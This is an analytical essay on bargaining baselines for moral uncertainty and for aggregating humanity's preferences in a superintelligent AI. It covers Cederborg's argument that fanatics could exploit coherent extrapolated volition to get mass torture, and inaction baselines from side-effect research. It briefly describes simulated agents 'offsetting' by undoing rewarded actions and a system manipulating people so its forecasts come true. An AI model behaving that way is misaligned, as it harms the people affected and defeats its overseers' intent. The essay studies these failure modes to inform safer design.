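Now change the credences to 60% in total utilitarianism and 40% in anti-natalism. The resource-share baseline is then worth 2 and −2, and so is the lottery, because everything is linear. Spending everything on nets would improve on this by 1 for utilitarianism and by 5 for anti-natalism. The bargaining rules correct the imbalance by giving some money to fertility and the rest to nets. How much they give can depend on whether we count total utilitarianism as one theory or as two identical ones with 30% credence each:

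| Rule | Fertility share, counted as one | Fertility share, counted as two |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, equal exponents (Kaczmarek and colleagues) | 12% | 21% |
| Nash, exponents equal to credences | 17% | 17% |
| Position Maximin (Lloyd) | 15% | 15% |

Equal exponents cause the same problem with how theories are counted here as they do with the random-dictator baseline. The other two rules avoid this problem. Kaczmarek and colleagues, however, describe the choice between equal and unequal exponents as unimportant for their purposes.

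Plant suggests that a deal may fail when one subagent is much richer. A subagent with £1,000 might rather spend it all on increasing the population, and let a subagent with £1 undo a little of its work, than compromise. Even if they can't agree on a compromise over the whole sum, each could move £1 to a charity they both like, since those two pounds would otherwise cancel out.

Dividing resources can also do more harm than not using them at all. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine 10 giraffes trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another as water rises. Blocking either shaft with bricks saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, while partly blocking both kills every animal. On Singer's view, all the animals count equally. On the philosopher Shelly Kagan's view, a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe. Someone with equal credence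 in the two views who divided her bricks between the shafts would get the worst outcome on both.

Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore treat this as a choice among four separate options and give each view a 50% chance of determining the choice. On Singer's view, the lottery is worth 15 giraffe lives and blocking neither shaft is worth 18. On Kagan's view, the figures are 7.5 and 9, so blocking neither is better than the lottery on both views. This result is sensible, but it comes from replacing the resource-share baseline with the random-dictator baseline.

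### Choices that cannot be shared

The same replacement is necessary in any single yes-or-no choice. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless you push a man, George, in front of it. You have 10% credence in a theory that tells you to push him and 90% in one that forbids it. The push can't be divided, and the theories have nothing to trade, so you would hold a lottery with a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest the alternative of doing whatever has the highest probability after bargaining, which here means leaving George alone. The theory with less credence then loses its guaranteed share, as it does with the hidden vote in the parliamentary model.

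When there are several indivisible units, Lloyd would hold a separate lottery for each, which brings the result closer to that of splitting the resource. If the donor has ten equal grants to make, a single lottery leaves the health theory with nothing 40% of the time, while ten separate lotteries do so about once in 10,000 times. If value is the square root of the share received, the ten lotteries are worth about 0.77 on average to the health theory, almost the same as the split.

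Plant prefers trading across decisions. In his example, someone is choosing between a salad and factory-farmed meat, which she would prefer. She has 40% credence that eating the meat is seriously wrong and 60% that both are permissible. He rejects both dividing the meal and drawing lots, because neither reflects how much more is at stake according to the theory that condemns meat. Instead, the permissive theory could accept the salad in return for, say, more charity work later.

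This requires a later decision that the permissive theory cares more about. It also leaves the baseline open, because what the majority theory gives up by agreeing to salad depends on what would happen without a deal. It gives up a certainty of meat if it could otherwise insist, but only a 60% chance if the theories would otherwise draw lots. Plant thinks the majority would seldom insist, since the minority could refuse to cooperate later.

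### Parties with resources of their own

Shares are easier to justify when the parties already own something. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) considers agents in parts of the universe so far apart that they can't communicate or affect one another. If they reason in similar ways, one agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that the others will cooperate too, so each may have reason to promote the others' values as well as its own. Because the agents never negotiate, it is unclear what failing to agree would mean.

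A natural baseline is the Nash equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best by its own values given what the others do. If an agent's total utility is the sum of what each agent contributes to it, everyone spends their own resources on their own aims. In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and gets constant returns, while Bob has 5 and gets returns that diminish separately on what each of them spends. If they spend only on their own aims, Alice gets a utility of 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. If Alice spends 1 unit on Bob's aims and he spends 2 on hers, she gets 11 and he gets about 3.9.

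Treutlein also considers the threat point from a 1953 paper by Nash, where each party chooses what it would do without an agreement in order to improve the bargain it gets. In Treutlein's example, two players get 3 each in the Nash equilibrium. If one of them can commit to an action that would leave it with 2 and the other with −3, the Nash solution gives the threatening player 4.75 and its victim 2.5, which is less than the victim would get in the equilibrium. Treutlein doubts that this is the right baseline, because people often can't commit to such actions and rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion.

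The Nash equilibrium has its own problem as a baseline when there are more than two parties, because some of them may do better by forming a coalition. Suppose that Ann and Ben, acting separately, each produce 5 for themselves and, as a side effect, 5 for Cat, who produces 5 for herself. The equilibrium is worth (5, 5, 15). If Ann and Ben worked together on a shared goal, they could get 8 each, but Cat would have only 5. They would therefore do better to leave an agreement worth (6, 6, 17), even though it improves on the equilibrium for everyone. The same is true of any agreement that gives Cat at least 15. Treutlein calls this a strong argument against using the equilibrium as a baseline.

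His alternative gives each party the best it can secure when the others, without making threats, cooperate among themselves in the way that is worst for it. In this example that is (5, 5, 5). This baseline doesn't make the agreement stable here, although he presents it as a way to do so. With equal weights, the Nash solution from (5, 5, 5) is (7, 7, 11), and Ann and Ben can still get 8 each on their own.

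The same difficulty arises when moral theories each own a share of the resources. If two theories can make a contract without a third, the third controls its own share but has no claim to benefits that depend on the other two failing to cooperate. For the third theory, "no agreement" could then mean either that nobody trades or that the other two trade without it.

### Why credences should set the shares

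One reader of Plant's paper objected that a theory of moral uncertainty should derive proportional shares rather than assume them. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's approach, credences affect bargaining power, and the bargain determines whether the money is divided in proportion to credence. Plant answered that it is natural to say a theory with 80% credence gets 80% of one's resources, but much less natural to say it gets 80% of the bargaining power. He accepted that the question of which version of internal bargaining is best is still open.

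Plant has a point, since using credences as exponents is an assumption too. When value is linear in money, the two assumptions give the same result, with 60% going to the donor's health theory under the weighted Nash solution from the anti-utopia point. In the square-root case that solution gives it 43%, so anyone who thinks 60% is still right has to defend proportional shares directly. Jane's proportional donation is also weak evidence for the property-rights approach, because that approach assumes proportional shares.

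## Parties that want others to fare badly

A party may want to use its share of control to harm the others. Under the random-dictator baseline, this desire can give it more bargaining power than a harmless party with the same weight. The problem emerged in a debate about what a superintelligent AI should do on behalf of all humanity, where the parties are billions of principals.

### Extrapolating what everyone wants

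The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew what it knows, could consider more arguments and understood themselves better. The AI should act on these extrapolated wishes to the extent that most people would share them.

Some wishes will still conflict. The proposal's 2016 description, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, suggests Bostrom's parliament for these cases, because it lets a party use much of its limited influence on the decision it cares about most. Most people would presumably gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. Animal-rights activists would then not need to seize control of the system.

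Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, considers a case in which the small group is the one that wants to hurt others. He assumes that every person has a delegate who represents her perfectly, so the result does not depend on mistakes about what people want. A few people, the fanatics, believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible. They most want the system to inflict this punishment, but they would trade a small chance of it for a large chance of a lesser one.

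The delegates negotiate as if the parliament would draw one vote at random. If the fanatics' delegates vote for maximum punishment, the heretics' delegates have to treat it as possible. They can't remove the risk by outvoting the fanatics, so they have to offer the fanatics something. If a small chance of maximum punishment is worse for the heretics than a large chance of a lesser punishment, their delegates will agree to vote for the lesser punishment. Almost everyone then votes for it, and the parliament chooses it.

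The lesser punishment can itself be horrific, because the argument only requires that the system could devise something far worse. In Cederborg's illustration, the system creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, designed so that she cares about them as much as possible, and tortures these minds for 10^15 subjective years.

Nobody in this example lies or bluffs. The fanatics would vote for maximum punishment even if nobody offered them anything, because they think it is right. The heretics' delegates spend their influence on what matters most to them, as the 2016 description of the parliament intended. A commenter on Cederborg's post objected that a well-designed procedure should make threats like this unprofitable. Refusing to give in to a threat can work because the person making it would usually rather not carry it out, but the fanatics want the punishment carried out.

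The fanatics can also divide their victims. In a variant Cederborg gives in reply to the same commenter, only half the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics agree to spare those heretics in return for their conversion and votes, and the system punishes the rest. Accepting this deal is the only way the converts can be sure of escaping punishment.

### The arithmetic

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital's page conceding the point, which he calls "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, worth −100 to the rest, and that the rest would create a future worth +1 to themselves. A future in which the rest get nothing is worth 0. The lottery is then worth

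0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

to the rest. They would therefore accept a future worth 0, in which the 1% control all the resources and leave everyone else unharmed.

More generally, let p be the hostile group's weight, h the harm its favourite option would do to the rest, and b the benefit the rest would get from their own favourite. The lottery is worse than nothing for the rest when (1 − p)b is less than ph, which means

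h/b > (1 − p)/p

With a hostile group of 1%, the random-dictator lottery is worse than nothing for everyone else if the possible harm to them is more than 99 times the possible benefit. The threshold is 999 times for a group of 0.1% and 4 times for a group of 20%. Above the threshold, the others would accept an outcome worse than nothing to avoid the lottery. For example, if the group is 1%, the benefit is worth 1 and hell is worth −1,000, the lottery is worth −9.01 to the others, so even an agreement worth −9 is an improvement.

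Yudkowsky concludes that the 1% could "steal the entire future", but the calculation supports only the weaker claim that the rest would rather lose everything than hold the lottery. The 1% might also accept many agreements that are better for the rest than losing everything. Suppose the 1% value hell at 1, the rest's favourite future at 0, and a harmless future under their own control at 0.5. The lottery is worth 0.01 to them, so a 2% chance of control is enough to match it. The weighted Nash solution gives them about a 3% chance of control, and otherwise the rest get their favourite future.

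That chance grows with the harm the 1% would like to do:

| Value of hell to the rest | Value of the lottery to the rest | Chance that the 1% get control, under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −0.01 | 3% |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | 12% |
| −5,000 | −49.01 | 52% |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | 100% |

The 1% get everything once the ratio of harm to benefit reaches about 9,800, which is roughly 1/p² rather than 1/p. At that ratio, the other 99% have such a low baseline that nearly all their gain comes from avoiding it, so giving up their own favourite future barely reduces the Nash product. In an earlier example, the same effect let a theory with 1% credence decide everything from a baseline of (−100, 0). Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore still holds under the Nash solution, but only at a higher ratio. That is no reassurance if Cederborg is right that the harm has no practical limit. The parliamentary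 model offers even less protection because it doesn't specify how the delegates divide the gains from a deal.

The anti-utopia point does worse than the lottery here. It sets the rest's baseline at −100 instead of at a 1% chance of −100. With that baseline, the Nash solution gives the 1% control with certainty once h/b reaches (1 − p)/p, the same ratio at which the lottery becomes worthless to the rest. Someone who rejects the random-dictator baseline because of Cederborg's argument therefore can't avoid the problem by switching to the anti-utopia point.

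The hostile group also needs something to trade. If its utility is exactly the reverse of the rest's, no option is better than the lottery for both sides, so the Nash solution is the lottery itself, with an actual 1% chance of hell. In Bostrom's parliament, which secretly takes the option with the most votes, the same group would lose, though the parliament does reward people who hate others but are open to a deal.

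### Five people and a cake

The example doesn't need astronomical numbers. The commenter who credited Cederborg with exposing a specific flaw suggested that his post would have been clearer if it had used five people, one of them a sadist, with some cake and some spanking.

Say that four of them want to share the cake equally, which is worth 1 to each. Being spanked is worth −5 to each of the four, and watching the fifth person eat the whole cake is worth 0. The fifth person values spanking the others at 1, eating the whole cake at 0.6 and sharing it at 0. Each of the five has a one-in-five chance of being dictator, so the lottery is worth 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 to each of the four and 0.2 to the fifth person. All five would rather let him eat the whole cake than hold the lottery.

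The Nash solution is a lottery in which he gets the whole cake with a probability of about 51% and they share it otherwise, so nobody gets spanked. If he had no interest in spanking anyone, there would be only two options to bargain over, and his chance of getting the whole cake would be 20%, less than half as high.

He would do better if he wanted something worse for the others. If the spanking were worth −10 to each of them, his chance would be 71%. If it were worth −2, his chance would be 39%, and the lottery would still be worth 0.4 to each of them. Hostility can therefore benefit a party well before the lottery becomes worse than nothing for the others.

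### Testing the assumptions

The argument depends on harm being much larger than benefit. In terms of cardinal utilities, a harm-to-benefit ratio above 99 means that someone would rather have nothing than accept a 99% chance of a wonderful future and a 1% chance of hell. Many people would surely refuse that gamble if hell were bad enough.

A commenter on Cederborg's post suggests that evolution produced the lopsidedness, and that minds designed for welfare might feel happiness as intense as their suffering. If harm and benefit were equal, the lottery would be worse than nothing only if the hostile group had more than half the weight. But the bargainers would be humans alive now, and their preferences could stay lopsided whatever future minds are like.

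A more serious difficulty arises if utility has a lower bound. Cederborg accepts that the heretics would refuse the lesser punishment if it were already close to the worst possible utility. He expects a large gap between the two punishments, because a heretic could comprehend everything in the lesser one, while a far cleverer mind would design the maximum punishment to horrify her in particular. This makes it likely that the maximum punishment would be worse for her, but doesn't show how much worse. On a bounded scale, outcomes beyond her comprehension might be only slightly worse than the worst she can comprehend. That would block the most extreme deals, but not milder ones such as handing over resources, which need only a ratio of the size in the table.

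It is unclear whether such hostility would survive reflection. The commenter who doubts the lopsidedness also guesses that no human's extrapolated wishes would include eternal torture, because people who advocate it are confused. Cederborg, in a comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, points out that people in many cultures have morally approved of stories in which heretics deserve eternal torture. But their approval doesn't settle what they would think with better information.

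Better information could also make people more hostile. Cederborg imagines two animal-rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who say the same things in public. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff assumes that other people would protect animals if they knew the facts. If he learned that many of them would still eat meat, he would want them punished, and he would learn this through extrapolation. Nobody knows how common people like Jeff are, but a procedure that gives them more influence than people like Todd depends on almost nobody being hostile, which is a strong assumption to make about eight billion people.

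Arbital's page favors including everyone because any narrower group invites a fight over who belongs to it, and because ignoring powerless people would be unfair to them. Leaving out the fanatics might not cause much conflict, though, since they are so unpopular. The page describes a safeguard in which the project's contributors, after their own wishes had been extrapolated in the same way, would vote for or against the result of extrapolating everyone's wishes. If they voted against it, the system would start again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would disregard everyone else if given unchecked power.

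This would probably exclude the fanatics. The justification is also neat, since someone who thinks it is fine to disregard others can hardly complain when others disregard them. But the contributors would also need a way to settle their own disagreements. If they used the same parliament, one hostile contributor in a hundred would have the same advantage among them.

Exclusion is less pressing for moral theories. Cederborg (2025) notes in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that it would be surprising if someone had credence in a theory whose goal was for her other theories to fare badly. But Yudkowsky's note also covers parties whose aims happen to be terrible for others without being hostile, and moral theories can easily be opposed like this, as total utilitarianism and anti-natalism are. The arithmetic applies to anyone with 1% credence in a theory whose favourite option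 is rated by her other theories as more than 99 times as bad as their own favourite is good.

That leaves the requirement to bargain as if the lottery were real. In the parliamentary model, the heretics make concessions to avoid a risk that doesn't exist, because the parliament never draws lots. If they knew this, they could vote for their favourite future and win. Cederborg explains why dropping the pretence wouldn't solve the problem. If 51% agreed about everything and had even a mild preference for the other 49% to suffer as much as possible, a sufficiently powerful system would act on that preference. Every voting rule that satisfies the Condorcet criterion, which requires choosing any option that beats every other in a one-to-one vote, has this result. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cares would hold back for fear of civil war, but a superintelligent system could persecute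 the minority without that risk.

The lottery therefore protects a large minority from an indifferent majority, but it also exposes everyone to a small minority that wants to do great harm. The AI researcher davidad proposes letting the dictator choose only among Pareto improvements. This would require a further baseline against which to measure improvement.

### Hostile parties with a share of resources

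Replacing the lottery with shares of resources doesn't solve the problem. In Yudkowsky's example, which he already states in terms of resources, a hostile party can do 100 units of harm with the resources that a friendly party needs to do 1 unit of good. If the 1% spend their share on harm and the rest spend theirs on their own favourite future, the result for the rest is again 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. But the harm is now certain if they don't agree, whereas the lottery would leave a 99% chance that nobody got hurt.

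The two baselines differ in value when harm isn't proportional to the resources used. If harm grows with the square root of resources, because the first attacks do the most damage per unit, then 1% of the resources does 10% of the maximum harm. The resource-share baseline is then worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 to the rest, much worse than the lottery. If harm grows with the square of resources, because serious harm requires a large operation, the 1% can do only a ten-thousandth of the maximum, and the baseline is worth 0.98. The resource-share baseline is therefore safer than the lottery only when a small share of resources can do disproportionately little harm.

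Ordinary property rights avoid some of this because owning a hammer doesn't include a right to hit people with it. The shares could carry a similar restriction, but someone would then have to decide which uses count as harming others. Restricting the preferences themselves raises the same question.

### Filtering preferences about other people

Cederborg's remedy is to give each person influence over which preferences about her the system counts. Under one version of his rule, the system ignores a preference about Steve unless the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. The same holds for preferences about everyone else.

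In the cake example, this removes the fifth person's wish to spank the others. His favourite remaining option is to eat the whole cake, and his chance of getting it falls from 51% back to 20%. Likewise, if the wish for hell held by the 1% in Yudkowsky's example isn't counted, and their next preference is to control the resources, the lottery is worth 0.99 to the rest. In both cases the hostile party loses only the advantage it got from hostility, and its weight stays the same.

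Defining what counts as a preference about someone is much harder. The commenter who objected to rewarding threats had proposed letting people delete all knowledge of themselves from others' minds, so that nobody could hold preferences about them. Cederborg answered that this wouldn't satisfy the fanatics, because they think it wrong for any AI to let heretics go unpunished, and that view isn't personal. But then they could describe their preference as being about how an AI should behave, without mentioning Steve. A workable filter would have to be based on what satisfying the preference would do to him, however it is worded.

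The filter protects the people whose wishes the system extrapolates, so it doesn't cover the minds in Cederborg's lesser punishment, which don't exist yet. If a preference for torturing those minds doesn't count as being about Steve, the fanatics can still hurt him by torturing minds he cares about. If it does count, because he cares about them, then everyone also gets a say over preferences about any animals, forests or other people's children they care about. Both readings seem wrong as general rules. Arbital's page considers a related case, in which 90% of people would happily own and hurt artificial people. The filter wouldn't give those artificial people any protection of their own.

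"Concern for well-being" is no clearer. Some persecutors sincerely believed that punishment would save the heretic's soul. If sincere concern is enough, their preference passes the filter without the heretic's approval. If the concern must be for what is really good for her, the system needs a theory of well-being before it can start, and the parties may disagree about that theory as much as about anything else. The filter would also exclude some preferences that most people consider legitimate, such as a victim's wish that an unrepentant attacker go to prison.

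In his 2025 restatement, Cederborg accepts that many cases will be unclear. He presents influence over preferences about oneself as necessary but not sufficient for safety. This position is easier to defend, because one doesn't have to settle the borderline cases to reject a proposal that clearly gives people no such influence.

He also argues that the same problem arises if we rescale everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are, and then add them up. Suppose Bob gives maximum utility to one option and the minimum to all the others. If there are a million options, rescaling puts his favourite 1,000 standard deviations above the rest. Someone whose utilities are spread evenly has only about 3.5 standard deviations between her best and worst options, so Bob can outvote nearly 300 such people. With 10^21 options he could outvote everyone alive, however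 bad his favourite option was for them.

The problem, according to Cederborg, is that any system that does what a group wants leaves each member without real influence over the system's goals for her. In his example, Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who enjoys it. Everyone else wants the system to change him, everyone feels equally strongly, and nobody has any views about autonomy. No system can both do what the group wants and give Dave influence over its goals for him, because the first requires changing him and the second requires leaving him alone.

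The example shows a conflict, but the conflict depends on why the others want Dave to stop. If they think knuckle-cracking is bad for his joints, their preference comes from concern for his well-being, and the 2023 rule would count it without his approval. To protect Dave in that case, the rule would have to drop its exception for concern. It would then also ignore a mother's wish for her adult son to stop drinking, unless he approved.

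One commenter on the 2025 post doubted that these were the right proposals to examine, arguing that developers are more likely to build systems that follow instructions. Cederborg answered that people could use such a system first and later build one that acts for all humanity, the order that Arbital's page also recommends. This exchange is about how urgent the problem is and does not affect the argument against the lottery.

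Even a better-defined filter would not help when a party's favourite option is disastrous for others but the party has no preferences about them, as when one moral theory's ideal is another's worst case. The filter then has nothing to remove, and the lottery still includes a chance of the disaster. Protecting the other parties requires a different baseline.

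## The inaction baseline

Under the inaction baseline, parties who don't agree get whatever follows if the agent or system does nothing. This outcome doesn't depend on anyone's favourite option, so one party's terrible favourite can't make it worse for the others.

Doing nothing is not the same as keeping things as they are. If a vase is moving along a conveyor belt towards a hard floor, it will break unless a robot acts to save it.

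### Idle agents and unchanged worlds

AI researchers worked out this difference between about 2018 and 2020, while looking for ways to stop AI agents from causing unwanted side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, trained simple simulated agents whose reward at each step was

task reward − β × deviation from a baseline state

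where β sets how heavily side effects count. One candidate for the baseline state is the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent began. Another is inaction, meaning the world as it would be by now if the agent had done nothing.

In one test, a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, and it can do so in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Eating is irreversible, so the starting-state baseline penalises the agent if the customer eats the sushi. Under this baseline, with two of the three measures of deviation, the agent took the sushi away and scored 0, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with the inaction baseline scored close to 1, because it does not penalise them for the customer eating sushi that would have been eaten anyway.

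In a bargain, the same difference determines who gives something up to prevent a loss. Suppose Mia and Tom have equal weights and share a robot with one free hour. Mia's vase is on the belt, and rescuing it takes no time. Mia values the vase at 1 and an hour of the robot's work at 1. Tom also values an hour of the robot's work at 1, and he cares about nothing else.

If the robot does nothing, the vase breaks, so the inaction baseline is (0, 0). The Nash solution is then (1, 1), so the robot rescues the vase and spends the whole hour working for Tom. The status-quo baseline is (1, 0), because Mia already has her vase. The solution is then (1.5, 0.5), so the robot still rescues the vase but splits the hour equally between Mia and Tom. Mia therefore gets half an hour less of the robot's time under the inaction baseline, even though rescuing her vase leaves Tom no worse off. That is fair only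 if she had no prior claim to an intact vase.

An agent can always do nothing, so at least one available outcome leaves everyone at or above the inaction baseline. The same may not be true of a status-quo baseline, because sometimes nothing the agent could do would preserve the present state.

### After the agent has acted

The inaction baseline can also lead an agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Their remedy is the stepwise inaction baseline, the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

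Bargaining doesn't penalize deviation from the baseline itself, so nobody has a reason to break the vase just to match it. But parties who bargain repeatedly face a similar choice between baselines. Suppose Mia and Tom bargain again the next day over another free hour. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, the vase is broken, so Mia has to give up her half of the hour again that day and every day after. If the baseline is stepwise, meaning what happens if the robot stops now, she keeps the vase and they share the hour. The stepwise baseline seems clearly better here.

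The stepwise inaction baseline can miss delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two projected futures, one in which the agent takes its latest action and one in which it does nothing instead. In both, the agent stays idle afterward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) shows that this comparison still misses some delayed effects, and recommends running the inaction baseline from the start instead. Researchers thus did not settle on one definition of inaction even for toy gridworld problems.

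Every version also needs a forecast of what would happen under inaction. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a study of side effects in more complex simulated worlds, points out that inaction in a chaotic environment leads to a distribution of outcomes rather than a single one. Parties who agree on the probabilities can use the average. If they disagree, a party has a stronger position when it is more optimistic about inaction. If Mia and Tom accepted that the vase had a 50% chance of surviving on its own, Mia's baseline would rise from 0 to 0.5, and she would get a quarter of the hour instead of none.

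A system can also have a reason to make the forecast come true. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), davidad proposes penalising plans that move the world away from the course it would take if no powerful AI acted. He calls this course the status quo, though here it counts as an inaction baseline. He warns that such a penalty gives a system a reason to control irrelevant things so that they go as predicted. If the system forecasts that the customer will eat the sushi, and she loses her appetite, it has a reason to make her eat. He proposes keeping the system deeply uncertain about what people will decide, so that leaving them alone is the best way to limit the largest possible deviation. A commenter asked how such a system could still do anything useful, since any useful act has countless knock-on effects on people's lives. A bargaining baseline avoids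 much of this difficulty because it only rules out making a party worse off.

### What counts as nothing

"Doing nothing" has a fairly clear meaning for a robot. Krakovna and colleagues define it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. They also mention Armstrong and Levinstein's alternative, in which nobody ever switches the agent on. If several people share a system, either definition means that they carry on without its help, which is close to the outside options people have in ordinary negotiations.

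Even for a machine, the definition can produce absurd baselines. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road crashes, as Krakovna and colleagues observe. Suppose the car has two passengers with equal weights, each of whom values her own destination at 1 and the other's at 0. A crash is worth −1 to one passenger and −0.5 to the other. With the crash as the baseline, the Nash solution gives the passenger who fears it more only a 25% chance of going where she wants. If the crash were worth −1.5 to her, she would have no chance. A better baseline would have the car follow the road while the passengers bargain, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such sensible defaults are hard to define without reference to a particular task.

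Morally uncertain people cannot avoid choosing, and every option they face may have victims. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who can either kill one person or let two die. She is undecided between total utilitarianism, on which killing the one is slightly better, and a common-sense theory, on which it is much worse. Doing nothing presumably means letting the two die, which is already the best option on the common-sense theory, so any chance of killing would leave that theory below its baseline. The Nash solution is therefore to let the two die, even if Jenny has 99% credence in utilitarianism.

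The inaction baseline therefore favours theories that treat allowing harm as less bad than doing harm, in exactly the cases where that distinction is disputed. A utilitarian can fairly ask why two deaths should be the default merely because they result from Jenny doing nothing.

The theories might differ on which option is the omission. A driver who sees a pedestrian and doesn't brake has done nothing in one sense, but most people would say that he killed her. The Nash formula doesn't require agreement on this, because it uses only the value each theory assigns to the resulting events, though somebody still has to specify those events.

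That choice can determine everything. Jenny also has to give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction, which utilitarianism strongly prefers, or to homeless people, which the common-sense theory slightly prefers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assign these utilities, with utilitarianism first:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

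If Jenny does nothing, the two people die, but what happens to the money depends on how she left her affairs. Suppose that each theory considers unspent money exactly as bad as the use it likes less. With equal credences, the results are:

| If Jenny does nothing, the money | Baseline | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| stays unspent | (−10, 9) | let two die, toss a coin for the money |
| goes to homeless people by standing order | (−10, 10) | let two die, fund homeless people |
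| goes to extinction risk by standing order | (9, 9) | let two die, fund extinction risk |

A payment instruction that Jenny has forgotten about could determine what she ought to do with a million dollars. It is hard to see why it should, if the aim is to respond to her moral uncertainty.

### What hostile parties lose

The strongest case for the inaction baseline comes from examples where the random-dictator baseline does worst. In the earlier example, 1% of people value a hell for everyone else at 1, a harmless future under their own control at 0.5, and everyone else's favourite future at 0. When bargaining starts from the random-dictator baseline, their chance of control grows as the hell gets worse for the others.

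Now suppose the baseline is a world in which the system does nothing, and both sides value it at 0. The 1% get a 1% chance of control, whether the others value hell at −1,000 or −10,000, because hell appears neither in the baseline nor in the agreement. The 1% therefore no longer gain anything from their wish to hurt people. Nor does the man who would like to spank the people he shares a cake with, provided that everyone values having neither cake nor spanking at 0.

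This works because an idle system harms nobody on the hostile party's behalf. But the inaction baseline doesn't stop a hostile party from resenting what others would gain. Suppose the 1% value the world without the system at 0.3, because the others have less there than in their own favourite future. The 1% will then reject any agreement that gives them less than a 60% chance of control, since it would be worth less than 0.3 to them. The Nash solution gives them slightly more than that despite their small weight, because it leaves no party below its baseline. If they valued the world without the system above 0.5, no lottery over these futures would be acceptable to both sides.

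Under the inaction baseline, no party can threaten people with something worse than the system's absence, but every party can veto improvements. A merely resentful party may do better with this veto than with the random-dictator lottery.

### When inaction is a disaster

Harmless parties can lose a great deal as well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's condition for a theory with little credence to get its way shows how much. Let a₁ be the favourite of theory 1, a₂ the favourite of theory 2, and d₁ and d₂ the values of the baseline to each. If a₁ and a₂ are the only options apart from lotteries between them, the Nash solution is a₂ for certain when

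p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − d₁)] × [(u₂(a₂) − d₂) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))]

The first fraction on the right is what theory 1 loses by conceding, divided by what it still gains over the baseline after conceding. The second is what theory 2 gains over the baseline from its own favourite, divided by what it would lose by conceding.

Suppose a river is about to flood a town, and the only way to prevent this is to divert the water through an orchard or through a warehouse. Someone has 99% credence in a theory on which sacrificing the orchard is slightly better, and 1% credence in a theory on which only the orchard's trees matter. If she does nothing, the flood will destroy the trees too. Writing the value under the first theory and then under the second, the orchard route is worth (1, 0), the warehouse route (0, 1), and inaction (−200, 0).

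The right-hand side of the condition is 1/200 × 1/1 = 0.005. The left-hand side is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. The condition holds, so the water goes through the warehouse.

To see why, let q be the chance of using the orchard route. The Nash solution maximises

(200 + q)^0.99 × (1 − q)^0.01

Raising q from 0 to 0.01 increases the first gain by one part in 20,000 and cuts the second by one part in 100. Even after weighting these changes by 0.99 and 0.01, the cut is about twice as large as the increase, so the best choice is q = 0. If inaction is worth −x to the 99% theory, that theory's chance of getting its way is 0.99 − 0.01x. The chance falls by one percentage point for each unit worse that inaction is, reaching 49% at −50 and zero at −99 or below. With the random-dictator baseline, it would be 99%.

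One could defend the result on the grounds that the 99% theory gets 200 of the 201 units it could gain. But the units may be large. If each stands for a thousand lives, the warehouse route kills a thousand people whom the orchard route would have spared, because of a theory about trees that the person almost certainly rejects. Nobody is seriously proposing to let the town flood, and neither theory favours it. They disagree only about where to send the water, and the fact that a flood would be terrible according to the 99% theory seems a poor reason to ignore that theory when choosing the route.

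Even when inaction is terrible, theory 1 loses its influence only if theory 2's favourite option would also avert the disaster, which makes u₁(a₂) − d₁ large. In the case of the woman who worries about insects, if ordinary morality considers effort spent on insects no better than doing nothing, it gains nothing over the baseline by conceding, so the insect theory can't take over in this way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases of apparent fanaticism meet their condition.

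Emergencies probably do, because there are usually several ways to respond and all of them are better than doing nothing. Among people, too, someone who will die without a system's help has much less bargaining power over everything else the system should do than someone who is comfortable without it.

### A lottery over improvements

An inaction baseline protects people from a hostile dictator, and a random-dictator baseline gives each party a share of control. davidad tries to combine the two. In a 2023 list, he wrote that plans for powerful AI should come as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens, and he proposed a Nash solution measured from a random-dictator policy. After Cederborg objected that fanatics would dominate such a bargain, davidad explained that the dictator would choose only among Pareto improvements on a world with no superintelligence.

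The procedure would first remove every option that leaves anybody worse off than they would be in a world without superintelligence. Each party would then pick its favourite from the remaining options, and a lottery over these picks, weighted as before, would be the baseline for the Nash solution. The first step would rule out hell for heretics, because the heretics would be worse off.

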